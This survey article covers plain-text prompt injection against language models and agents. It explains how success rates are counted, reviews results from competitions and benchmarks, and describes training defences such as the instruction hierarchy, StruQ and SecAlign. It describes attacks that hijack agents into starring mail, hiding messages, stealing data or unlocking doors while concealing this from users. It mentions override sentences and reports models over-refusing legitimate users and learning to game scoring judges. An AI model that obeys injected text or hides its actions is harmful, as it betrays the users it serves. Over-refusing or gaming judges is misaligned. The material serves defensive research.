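# How often plain-text prompt injection works on language models, and whether keyword filters can stop it

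## What is a plain-text prompt injection, and how is its success counted?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that gets the model to follow an instruction its developer or user did not give or want. In a *plain-text prompt injection*, the text is ordinary readable language, such as a sentence in an email or a comment on a web page. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build products on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The attack can make a chatbot write something foolish. It can do more damage to users of an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or operating a computer, because an agent can send mail or delete files.

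### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. The developer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees, and the user types a message. If the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, the tool's output is also text. The software around the model joins all of this text into one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

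OpenAI (2025) documents the message format for its gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a special token, the name of a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), a second special token that ends this header, the content, and a third special token that closes the message. The model therefore receives a role label for every piece of text. OpenAI also specifies an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the roles in case instructions conflict: system outranks developer, developer outranks user, and tool output comes last. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to follow such a ranking, because models at the time often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's.

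But a label is just more tokens, so it influences the model's prediction without separating instructions from data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for nearly thirty years attackers have typed SQL commands into web forms meant for ordinary data. The parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the visitor's data apart, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives much the same explanation in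 its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, saying that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style than from its role label.

The mixing of instructions and data may not be a permanent feature of language models. An ordinary model starts from the same internal representation of a word whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the representation of every data token, so that the two differ from the first layer of the network onward. Models altered in this way separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. The separation is still weaker than a parameterised query provides, but the result suggests that part of the problem comes from a design that engineers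 could change.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a *direct injection*, the user is the attacker. For example, a user of a translation service might type text meant to override the developer's instructions and make the model do a different task.

In an *indirect injection*, the attacker places the injection in material the model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool result, and doesn't need access to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that when a model retrieves text written by strangers, processing it is comparable to running their code. An attacker could put the text on a page that a search engine will find, or send it by email. They also described a case in which a user copies a passage containing an injection from the attacker's website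 and pastes it into a chatbot. The user enters the injection but doesn't intend to override anything, so it makes more sense to count this case as indirect. A direct injection works against the developer, but NIST notes that an indirect one often harms the user whose task the model is carrying out.

*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance to help with a phishing email. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using the term for jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application through untrusted text that the application joins to a trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. The two can overlap, as in NIST's description of an attacker who injects a jailbreak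 to override a system prompt.

Word-based defences are affected by this difference because a jailbreak usually asks for something objectionable, which tends to have a name that a filter can match. An injection may instead ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a message, which is wrong only because the person asking isn't authorised to request it.

"Plain text" here means text a person could read, so fluent sentences count even if an attacking program wrote them. The term excludes attacks carried by images or sound recordings. It also excludes machine-optimised strings, which a search program assembles by testing many candidates against a model and which often look like gibberish.

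Screenshots are a borderline case. Some agents operate a computer using images of the screen, so readable words reach them as pixels. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and government institutes. Eight of its 41 scenarios used screenshots, with injections placed in sidebars, advertisements and similar parts of a page. It seems reasonable to count these injections as plain text because they still rely on their wording to influence the model, although a filter that scans only text would miss them. Willison describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave that doesn't count as plain text, because the model read words in an image that were too faint for a human to see.

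### An example: the inbox

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to summarise her morning's mail. The agent can read, star and archive messages. One of the twelve messages, a newsletter from a garden centre, contains an instruction for any software that reads it to star it as important. Neither the woman nor the agent's developer wanted the newsletter starred.

The injection succeeds if the assistant stars the newsletter and returns a normal-looking summary that does not mention the star. It fails if the assistant just summarises the newsletter like the other eleven messages. It still fails if the summary reports that the newsletter asks programs to star it, because the assistant has accurately described the request without obeying it.

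Several outcomes lie in between. The assistant might star the newsletter and tell her, in which case she can undo it. It might try to star the newsletter but pick the wrong message, or describe the newsletter as important without starring it. It might also react to the injected text by refusing to summarise anything. A test would then record a failed attack because the garden centre didn't get its star, even though she has no summary. If the attacker had instead wanted to make the assistant useless, which Greshake and colleagues list as a possible aim, the same refusal would count as a success.

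If she had told the assistant to do whatever her sister's messages asked, the same behaviour could have been helpful, because an instruction in her sister's mail would carry her own authority. Wallace and colleagues say a model should follow lower-ranked instructions that agree with the higher-ranked ones, and ignore or refuse those that do not. They warn that a model which never followed any lower-ranked instruction would resist injection but be much worse at following instructions in general.

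Test designers have to decide in advance whether a partly successful attack counts, and that choice can change the result a great deal. The competition also had an inbox scenario, in which a user asked an agent to check for urgent mail and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used two judges, and an attack had to pass both. The first was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and the second was a language model that scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for that model. If only the action had counted, the rate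 would have been about 16%, nearly twice as high.

### Two rates from the same results

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal under a test's rules. Tests commonly consist of scenarios, each with a task, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker, and attackers make many attempts at each scenario. The rate can be either the share of all attempts that succeed (the *attempt-level rate*) or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds (the *scenario-level rate*).

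The invented results below come from ten scenarios with 20 attempts each.

| Scenario | Successes in 20 attempts | At least one success? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 3 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | 0 | no |
| 10 | 1 | yes |
| **All** | **10 of 200 (5%)** | **7 of 10 (70%)** |

Both percentages are correct. The first is the share of single attempts that succeed, and the second is the share of the ten scenarios in which at least one of an attacker's 20 attempts succeeds. Neither rate determines the other. Ten successes give an attempt-level rate of 5% however they are distributed, but the scenario-level rate would be 10% if all ten fell in one scenario and 100% if one fell in each.

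Real results show the same pattern. In the competition, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that entered the final results, or 35%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by attempts, but just under three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. Participants made several hundred attempts per scenario on average and chose where to spend their effort. The share of scenarios with at least one success can only rise as attempts accumulate.

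Laboratories have begun to publish both numbers. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.8, after professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments.

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by tries, which gives a rate of 3.2% over all models. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

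### Repeated attempts and attackers who learn

A third way of counting sits between the two rates. *Success within k attempts* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same target succeeds. For the invented results it is 5% at *k* = 1 and 70% at *k* = 20. An attacker with only five tries per scenario, drawn at random from the 20, would succeed in about 23% of scenarios. (If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the figure would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, an assumption that real attacks often break.)

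A success rate means little without *k*, the number of attempts allowed. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both figures are for 15 attempts, so they show considerably stronger resistance than the same rates for a single attempt would.

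It also matters whether the attacks are adapted to the target. A *fixed attack set* replays previously collected attacks without changing them for the model under test, so it takes little effort to run and repeat. An *adaptive attacker* is a person or program that revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds. Anthropic tests its browser agent with an adaptive program that tries and combines techniques already known to work and gets 100 attempts per environment.

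The two kinds of test can give very different results. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

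Fixed sets of attacks do not always give the lower success rate, however. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% in the competition itself. Every replayed attack had already worked on some model, whereas the competition's figure includes all the failures. They object that fixed sets become outdated, because attackers and defenders change their methods while the sets still measure resistance to older attacks.

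### Filters and detectors

Developers can also screen text without relying on the model's judgement. A *keyword filter* blocks text containing listed words, phrases or character patterns, without interpreting its meaning. A *trained detector* is a model trained to flag injected instructions, or a classifier trained to do so from a model's internal state. *Residual success* is the attack success that remains with either defence in place, and a *false positive* is harmless text that the defence blocks.

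A word list is the simpler of the two to build. David C advises being wary of any such list, because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. In the inbox example, a list might also flag honest mail, since plenty of it contains "star", "message" and "important". How much either problem matters in practice depends on how far the success rate of plain-text injection has fallen since the first measurements, and on whether a word list could catch the attacks that still succeed. Published tests can help answer both questions.

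## How often did injection work before models were trained to resist it?

The first success rates were published in November 2022, and over the next year and a half researchers found that injection often worked. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models that their makers have since replaced. Nearly all of these tests came before OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The rates are a historical baseline, not estimates for current models.

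### The first tests, 2022 and early 2023

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested direct injection on five versions of GPT-3. The researchers took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, for tasks such as correcting grammar, and inserted short handwritten attacks where a user's text would normally go. The attacker's aim was either to make the model print a chosen string (*goal hijacking*) or to make it reveal the developer's instructions (*prompt leaking*). Against text-davinci-002, the most capable version, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time. Prompt leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time with the best of three phrasings and 2.9% with the worst.

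The success rate also depended on the string that the attack tried to make the model print. Goal hijacking succeeded 70.0% of the time with a harmless string, 58.6% with an expression of hatred and 49.3% with a call for violence. A filter that checked only for offensive output would have missed the attacks with harmless strings, which succeeded most often.

Greshake and colleagues tested indirect injection a few months later. They built a mock chat application on GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, and gave it tools for searching the web, reading pages, handling email and storing notes. The tools returned only prepared content, so no request reached a real website or mailbox. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

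Injected text got Bing Chat to ask users for personal information and recommend fraudulent links, and it got the mock email assistant to send the injection on to the user's contacts. In most cases the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but it did not screen text from web pages in the same way. Copilot was harder to manipulate, and the injections lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations show that indirect injection could work on deployed products, but without success rates they don't show how often it did.

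### Two public games, 2023

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with $37,500 in prizes. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models: GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google. Each of the ten challenges placed the player's text inside a prompt for an ordinary task, such as translation. The player had to make the model output a specific phrase or a hidden key.

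Players could practise before submitting, and the two stages produced very different rates. In practice, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded. Among the 41,596 prompts that players submitted for scoring, 83.2% did, since people mostly submitted what they had already seen work. The practice rates by model were 8.5% for FlanT5-XXL, 7.4% for GPT-3 and 7.2% for ChatGPT. (The paper's caption assigns these counts to the submissions, but they add up to the practice total.)

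These rates are a poor basis for ranking the three models, because players chose which model to attack. The organisers doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for FlanT5-XXL, so different players probably attacked each model, and with different amounts of persistence.

The rules helped players by letting them see the whole prompt around their text, which an outsider attacking a real product usually can't. Other rules made success harder, because the model had to output the exact phrase and nothing after it, and shorter attacks earned more points. Some challenges also rejected input containing certain words. Players spent the most time on two of these, and players interviewed by the organisers considered a neighbouring challenge easy because it had no such filter. Players still solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, including the ones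 with word filters. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji.

Schulhoff and colleagues suggest that a simple program that counts words might detect some attacks, because certain words were common in the players' prompts. They add that attackers who knew the counts could adapt.

The second game, described in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), ran entirely on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each player protected a simulated bank account by writing instructions that told the model to output "access granted" only when someone entered a secret code. Other players tried to get in without knowing the code or seeing the instructions. The researchers collected 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct, and 46,457 defences.

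The game saved a defence only if it let its own code through, so nobody could win by telling the model to refuse everything. High-ranked players who attacked low-ranked accounts faced extra restrictions, such as a ban on vowels. But players could read every attack made on their own accounts and reuse the successful ones, so good attacks spread quickly.

To compare models, Toyer and colleagues built two fixed tests by pairing attacks from the game with defences. The hijacking test contained 775 attempts to gain access without the code, and the extraction test contained 569 attempts to make the model reveal it. The researchers kept a pair only if the attack beat at least two of three reference models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2. This selection partly explains high success rates against those three. In the hijacking test, attacks succeeded 81.6% of the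 time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 46.9% against Claude 2.0 and 15.7% against GPT-4.

Meta's smallest Llama 2 model had a hijacking rate of 33.9%, lower than Claude 2.0's, but it accepted the correct code for only 19.1% of the defences, compared with 81.7% for GPT-4. It often refused attackers and legitimate users alike, sometimes on the grounds that denying someone access over a password would be unethical. A low hijacking rate is of little use if the model no longer does its job, and later benchmarks have mostly measured both resistance to attacks and performance on the intended task.

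The game was also an early test of role labels. The opening instructions had the system label and the attack had the user label, yet players regularly got the model to follow the attack over the opening instructions. The results hardly changed when Toyer and colleagues tried other arrangements of the labels.

### The first benchmarks for indirect injection, 2023 and 2024

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for indirect injection. It tested models that answered questions or wrote summaries but could not take actions. The researchers inserted 125 attacker instructions into emails, news articles, tables and programming questions. Combining instructions, documents and positions in the text gave 86,250 test prompts, but these were less varied than the total suggests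 because there were only 400 documents. The researchers used fixed rules, a language model as judge and a program that detects a text's language to decide whether a reply had followed the injection.

All 25 models tested were vulnerable to some degree. The average success rate was 11.8%. GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 31.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 26.2%. GPT-4's rate varied by task, from 15.2% for questions about emails to 39.2% for summaries.

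Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested agents in *InjecAgent*. They combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, such as unlocking the user's front door or obtaining medical records, to get 1,054 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent called the harmful tool or, for data theft, if it both retrieved the data and sent it to the attacker. The tools were simulated, and each test began after the agent had received the attacker's text. Zhan and colleagues excluded malformed replies because they could not classify them as obeying or resisting.

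Each case was run twice, once with the attacker's request alone and once with a fixed sentence before it telling the model to disregard its other instructions. When GPT-4 was the agent and was prompted to write out its reasoning before each tool call, the request alone succeeded in 23.6% of cases, and adding the sentence raised that to 47.0%. The request alone succeeded much less often against versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to call tools, at 6.6% for GPT-4 and 3.8% for GPT-3.5. The highest rate was 86.9%, for a prompted Llama 2 70B.

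Claude 2 was the only agent for which the override sentence lowered the success rate, from 11.4% to 3.4%. Its replies also flagged the request as suspicious much more often with the sentence present. Zhan and colleagues suggest that well-known attack wording can make a model more likely to flag an attack, as well as more likely to follow it. They also point out that developers could easily filter out a fixed sentence. Such a filter would not have stopped the bare requests, which contained no override wording and still succeeded against GPT-4 in almost a quarter of cases.

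The third and most realistic benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used working simulations of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent had to find the right tools and finish the user's task itself, which took up to 18 calls. Pairing the 97 user tasks with the attacker goals for the same environment gave 629 security cases.

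Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to check whether an injection had succeeded. The code inspected the simulated environment afterwards, for instance to see whether money had left the account. They did not use a language model as judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

The attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding an existing detector lowered that to 8%. Without an attack, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks. When an attack was present, most models' scores fell by 10 to 25 percentage points.

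### What the early attacks had in common

Most of these attacks were simple. Perez and Ribeiro wrote theirs by hand. Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,000 prompts from their competition, and almost every one contained a plain instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues found that knowing more about the victim or the system helped the attacker only slightly. Toyer and colleagues looked for real applications to test with the more elaborate attacks from their game, but they could usually override an application's instructions without them.

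Requests that looked harmless also tended to work better than alarming ones, as with the strings in the GPT-3 tests. In *InjecAgent*, the prompted GPT-4 carried out 14.7% of the directly harmful bare requests but completed 31.9% of the data thefts, which began with an ordinary-looking request to fetch information. Attacks in *AgentDojo* rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. This is a problem for filters built around sensitive words, because those words were more likely to appear in the attacks that models already resisted best.

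### Were more capable models easier to hijack?

Several of these papers conclude that more capable models were more vulnerable to injection. The usual explanation is that a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better.

Goal hijacking generally succeeded more often against larger GPT-3 models. The success rate was 13.8% against the smallest model, text-ada-001, and 58.6% against text-davinci-002. One exception was text-curie-001, which had a lower rate (23.8%) than the smaller text-babbage-001 (29.5%).

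Yi and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded on each model with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better. Higher-rated models tended to be more vulnerable on text tasks (a correlation of 0.66), but there was almost no correlation on programming questions (−0.03). One large exception was WizardLM-70B, which had the third-highest rating of the 25 models. Attacks on it succeeded only 8.0% of the time overall, and just five models had a lower rate.

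Three of the research teams tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results for these models can be compared more directly. The table gives attack success rates, with the *Tensor Trust* figures converted from the share of attacks that failed.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, all tasks | 26.2% | 31.0% |
| BIPIA, programming questions only | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| InjecAgent, prompted, bare request | 23.7% | 23.6% |
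| InjecAgent, prompted, with override sentence | 39.8% | 47.0% |
| InjecAgent, fine-tuned, bare request | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| InjecAgent, fine-tuned, with override sentence | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 81.6% | 15.7% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 87.7% | 30.9% |

GPT-4 was somewhat more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo in three rows, about equally vulnerable in two, slightly less vulnerable in one, and far less vulnerable in the two *Tensor Trust* rows. The selection of attacks exaggerates the *Tensor Trust* gap, because players had developed them against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also one of the reference models used to select attacks for the test. But GPT-4 also had a much lower hijacking rate than Claude 2.0 and the Llama 2 models, which were not reference models, and it still accepted most of the correct codes.

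Part of the apparent link between capability and vulnerability comes from how the tests count success. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models were easier to attack, but they note that weak models often follow the injection but fail to complete the attacker's task, which the test counts as resistance. Zhan and colleagues left out malformed replies, which should remove some of this effect. In their results, Qwen-1.8B was more vulnerable than the much larger Qwen-72B (29.7% against 23.2% for the bare request).

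So the claim describes a tendency among the models of 2022 to 2024, mainly on text tasks, and has too many exceptions to be a rule. In *InjecAgent*, the prompted and fine-tuned GPT-4 agents differed much more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in the same setup. The two GPT-4 agents also had different prompts and model versions, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a model's training could matter more than its general ability.

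### What the fixed tests can still measure

In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude models had saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection, meaning that their scores were so close to perfect that they barely differed. This is Anthropic's claim about its own models, and it does not show that all other developers' models score as well. Anthropic also stopped reporting results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

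Fixed attack sets go out of date, so a good score on an old one is weak evidence that a model is secure. A bad score is still informative, because if attacks published in 2023 still work on a model, anyone can look them up and use them.

Researchers can also use old tests to compare defences, if the model being tested is vulnerable enough for a defence to make a difference. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) used BIPIA to evaluate a detector on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-7B, for which Yi and colleagues had measured attack success rates of 26.2% and 10.5%. This kind of comparison can show which defence stops more of the old attacks, but not how much protection that defence would add to a current model.

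AgentDojo may stay useful for longer because its designers expected the attacks to go out of date and made them replaceable. Its success checks examine what the agent did, so they work regardless of the injection's wording. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, up from the original 629. *StepGuard* (August 2026) used AgentDojo to test models that screen an agent's tool calls, measuring how many attacks got through and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completed.

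## How does training teach a model to ignore injected instructions, and how far does it lower the rate?

A language model becomes an assistant through *instruction tuning*, in which developers train it on requests paired with good answers to make those answers more probable. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) argues that this step is a core reason why prompt injection works, because it teaches the model to act on instructions anywhere in its input. The training methods proposed since 2024 all add examples in which some of the text contains an instruction that the model should ignore. The methods differ in where these examples come from and in what the training rewards.

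### Examples built from a ranking of sources

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy of April 2024 had three ranks (system, user and tool output). OpenAI added the developer role later. To train a model to follow this hierarchy, Wallace and colleagues needed examples of lower-ranked instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones and examples that conflict with them.

For instructions that fit with the system message, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split each request up. The system message might ask for a poem and the user's message for Spanish. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had come from the system message.

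When instructions conflicted, the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In the inbox example, the right answer would be an ordinary summary of all twelve messages, with no star on the newsletter. If ignoring the instruction left the model with nothing sensible to do, it was trained to refuse.

In a task such as translation, no instruction inside the text is meant for the model. To collect training answers, the researchers gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any such instruction as data. They used GPT-4 to find the answers where the injection had still succeeded, and discarded them. They then trained on the remaining answers with the extra message removed, so that the model learned to behave as if the message were there.

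To train a model against indirect injection, the researchers trained a separate attacking model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. The attacking model inserted instructions into search results and was rewarded when it misled the defending model. The defending model then learned to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instructions.

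Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool result as one the model should ignore. This rule is easy to train, but it would also stop an assistant from carrying out requests in an email from the user's sister, even when the user had asked it to. They list the rule as something to refine.

They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing it with a copy that had the same training without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. They had deliberately left some kinds of attack out of the training, including jailbreaks, password extraction and injections through tools other than the browser. Resistance to these rose by up to 34%. This gain is more encouraging, though smaller, because the model could not have learned the answers from similar examples. Describing the hierarchy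 in the system message, without any training, worked much less well.

The trained model followed ordinary, non-conflicting instructions almost as well as the baseline. It did worse on two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks: questions about the system message and requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues did not expect users to notice this in normal use. They also thought the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini.

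### Reserved markers between instruction and data

StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, finished a few months before OpenAI's paper, has only two ranks, prompt and data. An application supplies the two as separate inputs. A program called the front end joins them with *reserved markers*, special tokens that have no other use, and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a marker. A specially trained model then reads the result.

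Chen and colleagues started from models that had not been instruction-tuned, and so had not already learned to follow instructions in the data. Ordinary training examples had an instruction before the marker and plain data after it, while attacked examples also had another instruction hidden in the data. On both kinds, the models learned to answer only the instruction before the marker.

The front end is a kind of keyword filter. Unlike most such filters, it can work from a complete list, because the developer chose the markers it looks for. Requests can be phrased in too many ways to list, so the front end doesn't filter ordinary sentences, and the model's training has to deal with any instructions they contain.

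The researchers tested versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of open models, against at least 15 types of attack. With StruQ, every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Llama, StruQ lowered the success rate of a program that uses a language model to write and revise its attacks from 97% to 9%. It lowered the rate for machine-optimised strings only from 97% to 58%. Those strings are mostly gibberish, so the 58% is not a rate for plain-text injection, but it shows that the model had learned to resist particular kinds of attack rather than to disregard everything after the marker.

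### Training on a wanted and an unwanted answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suggest that the weakness comes from what StruQ trains the model to do. Training tries to reduce a number called the *loss*. For StruQ, the loss on one attacked example is

−log p(w | x)

where *x* is the input, including the injection, *w* is the wanted answer and p(w | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable, and the answer that obeys the injection doesn't appear in it at all. This would matter little in a program that sorts pictures into a few categories, because raising the probability of the right category lowers the others. A language model can write endlessly many different replies, so the wanted reply can become more probable without the unwanted one becoming less so.

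SecAlign therefore trains on both answers. Each example contains an input with an injection, a reply to the legitimate instruction and a reply to the injected one. In the inbox example, the wanted reply would be the summary, and the unwanted one would follow the instruction in the newsletter. Developers often use this kind of training to fit models to human preferences, which normally requires people to compare answers. SecAlign doesn't need these comparisons because the security rule already determines which reply is better.

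*May I have your Attention?* (2025) identifies the training method as Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. The standard DPO loss for one example is

L = −log σ( β · log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − β · log [p(u | x) / p₀(u | x)] )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the input with the injection in it, *w* is the wanted answer and *u* is the unwanted one.
- *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer.
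- *p*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training began, gives to the same answer.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It sets how strongly the loss responds to a change away from the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The first fraction measures how much more probable the wanted answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the unwanted answer. The loss depends on the difference between their logarithms. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the wanted answer ten times as probable and the unwanted answer a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β at 0.1. If both answers instead become ten times as probable, the DPO loss stays at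 0.69, whereas StruQ's loss would fall by 2.3, as if the model had improved.

Chen and colleagues trained models on only two simple kinds of attack and tested them on more sophisticated ones. Handwritten attacks succeeded 0% of the time on all five models. Machine-optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and less than a quarter as often as against models defended with StruQ. The strongest one succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 3 8B Instruct. The models remained about as useful as before.

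Attackers in these tests had full access to the model, which attackers of commercial products rarely have. But the tasks were single questions and answers, and agents that call tools over many steps offer more places for an injection. Meta has since released a 70-billion-parameter model trained with an improved version of SecAlign. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, describe it as more robust than existing industry solutions, especially when used as an agent. *May I have your Attention?* presents attacks that use knowledge of a model's architecture to break defences trained in this way, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than the low rates in the original tests suggest.

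### Conflicts that a program can score

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of training tasks that extend the instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) wanted to use reinforcement learning, so that the model would practise on conflicting instructions and receive a score instead of copying prepared answers. They describe several ways this can go wrong. If the task is hard, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to whose instruction it followed. If another language model does the scoring, the model in training may learn to fool it. The model may also learn to refuse everything that mentions a password, because refusing earns a full score.

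They first stated the hierarchy as a rule about sets. The rule starts with every possible response and keeps only those that satisfy the highest-ranked source's instructions. It then narrows the set in the same way for each lower source in turn, ignoring any conflicting instruction that would leave no responses. For example, if a developer requires valid JSON, a standard data format, and a user asks for Spanish, the model should produce JSON containing Spanish. If the user asks for no JSON, no response could satisfy both, so the model should follow the developer's instruction.

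This rule works better for conflicts between developers and users than for instructions in emails. A user who asks for a summary hasn't forbidden the model to star a newsletter, so the rule, taken literally, would let it follow the garden centre's instruction to do so. To resist that kind of injection, the model needs a further instruction, or a learned assumption, that strangers' requests carry no authority.

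The tasks are deliberately easy. A higher-ranked message might require the model to include a certain word, avoid emoji or never reveal a PIN, and a short Python program can check whether the response complied. Some tasks combine up to six such constraints, and others require the model to find something in a message and report it in a strict format. A final group contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said isn't confidential, and the model fails these if it refuses.

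Each training task has a gap for the lower-ranked message, which a second language model without safety guardrails fills. This attacker proposes a message, and a program checks whether the model being trained, called the defender, broke its instructions. The attacker uses the result to revise the message until it succeeds or runs out of tries. The defender then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and training makes the ones that pass more probable. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder to resist because it tests each draft on a defender that keeps improving.

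Guo and colleagues used this method on GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The table gives some of their results, and higher numbers are better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Tensor Trust attacks, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
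| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests based on Tensor Trust | 91% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chats judged better than those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

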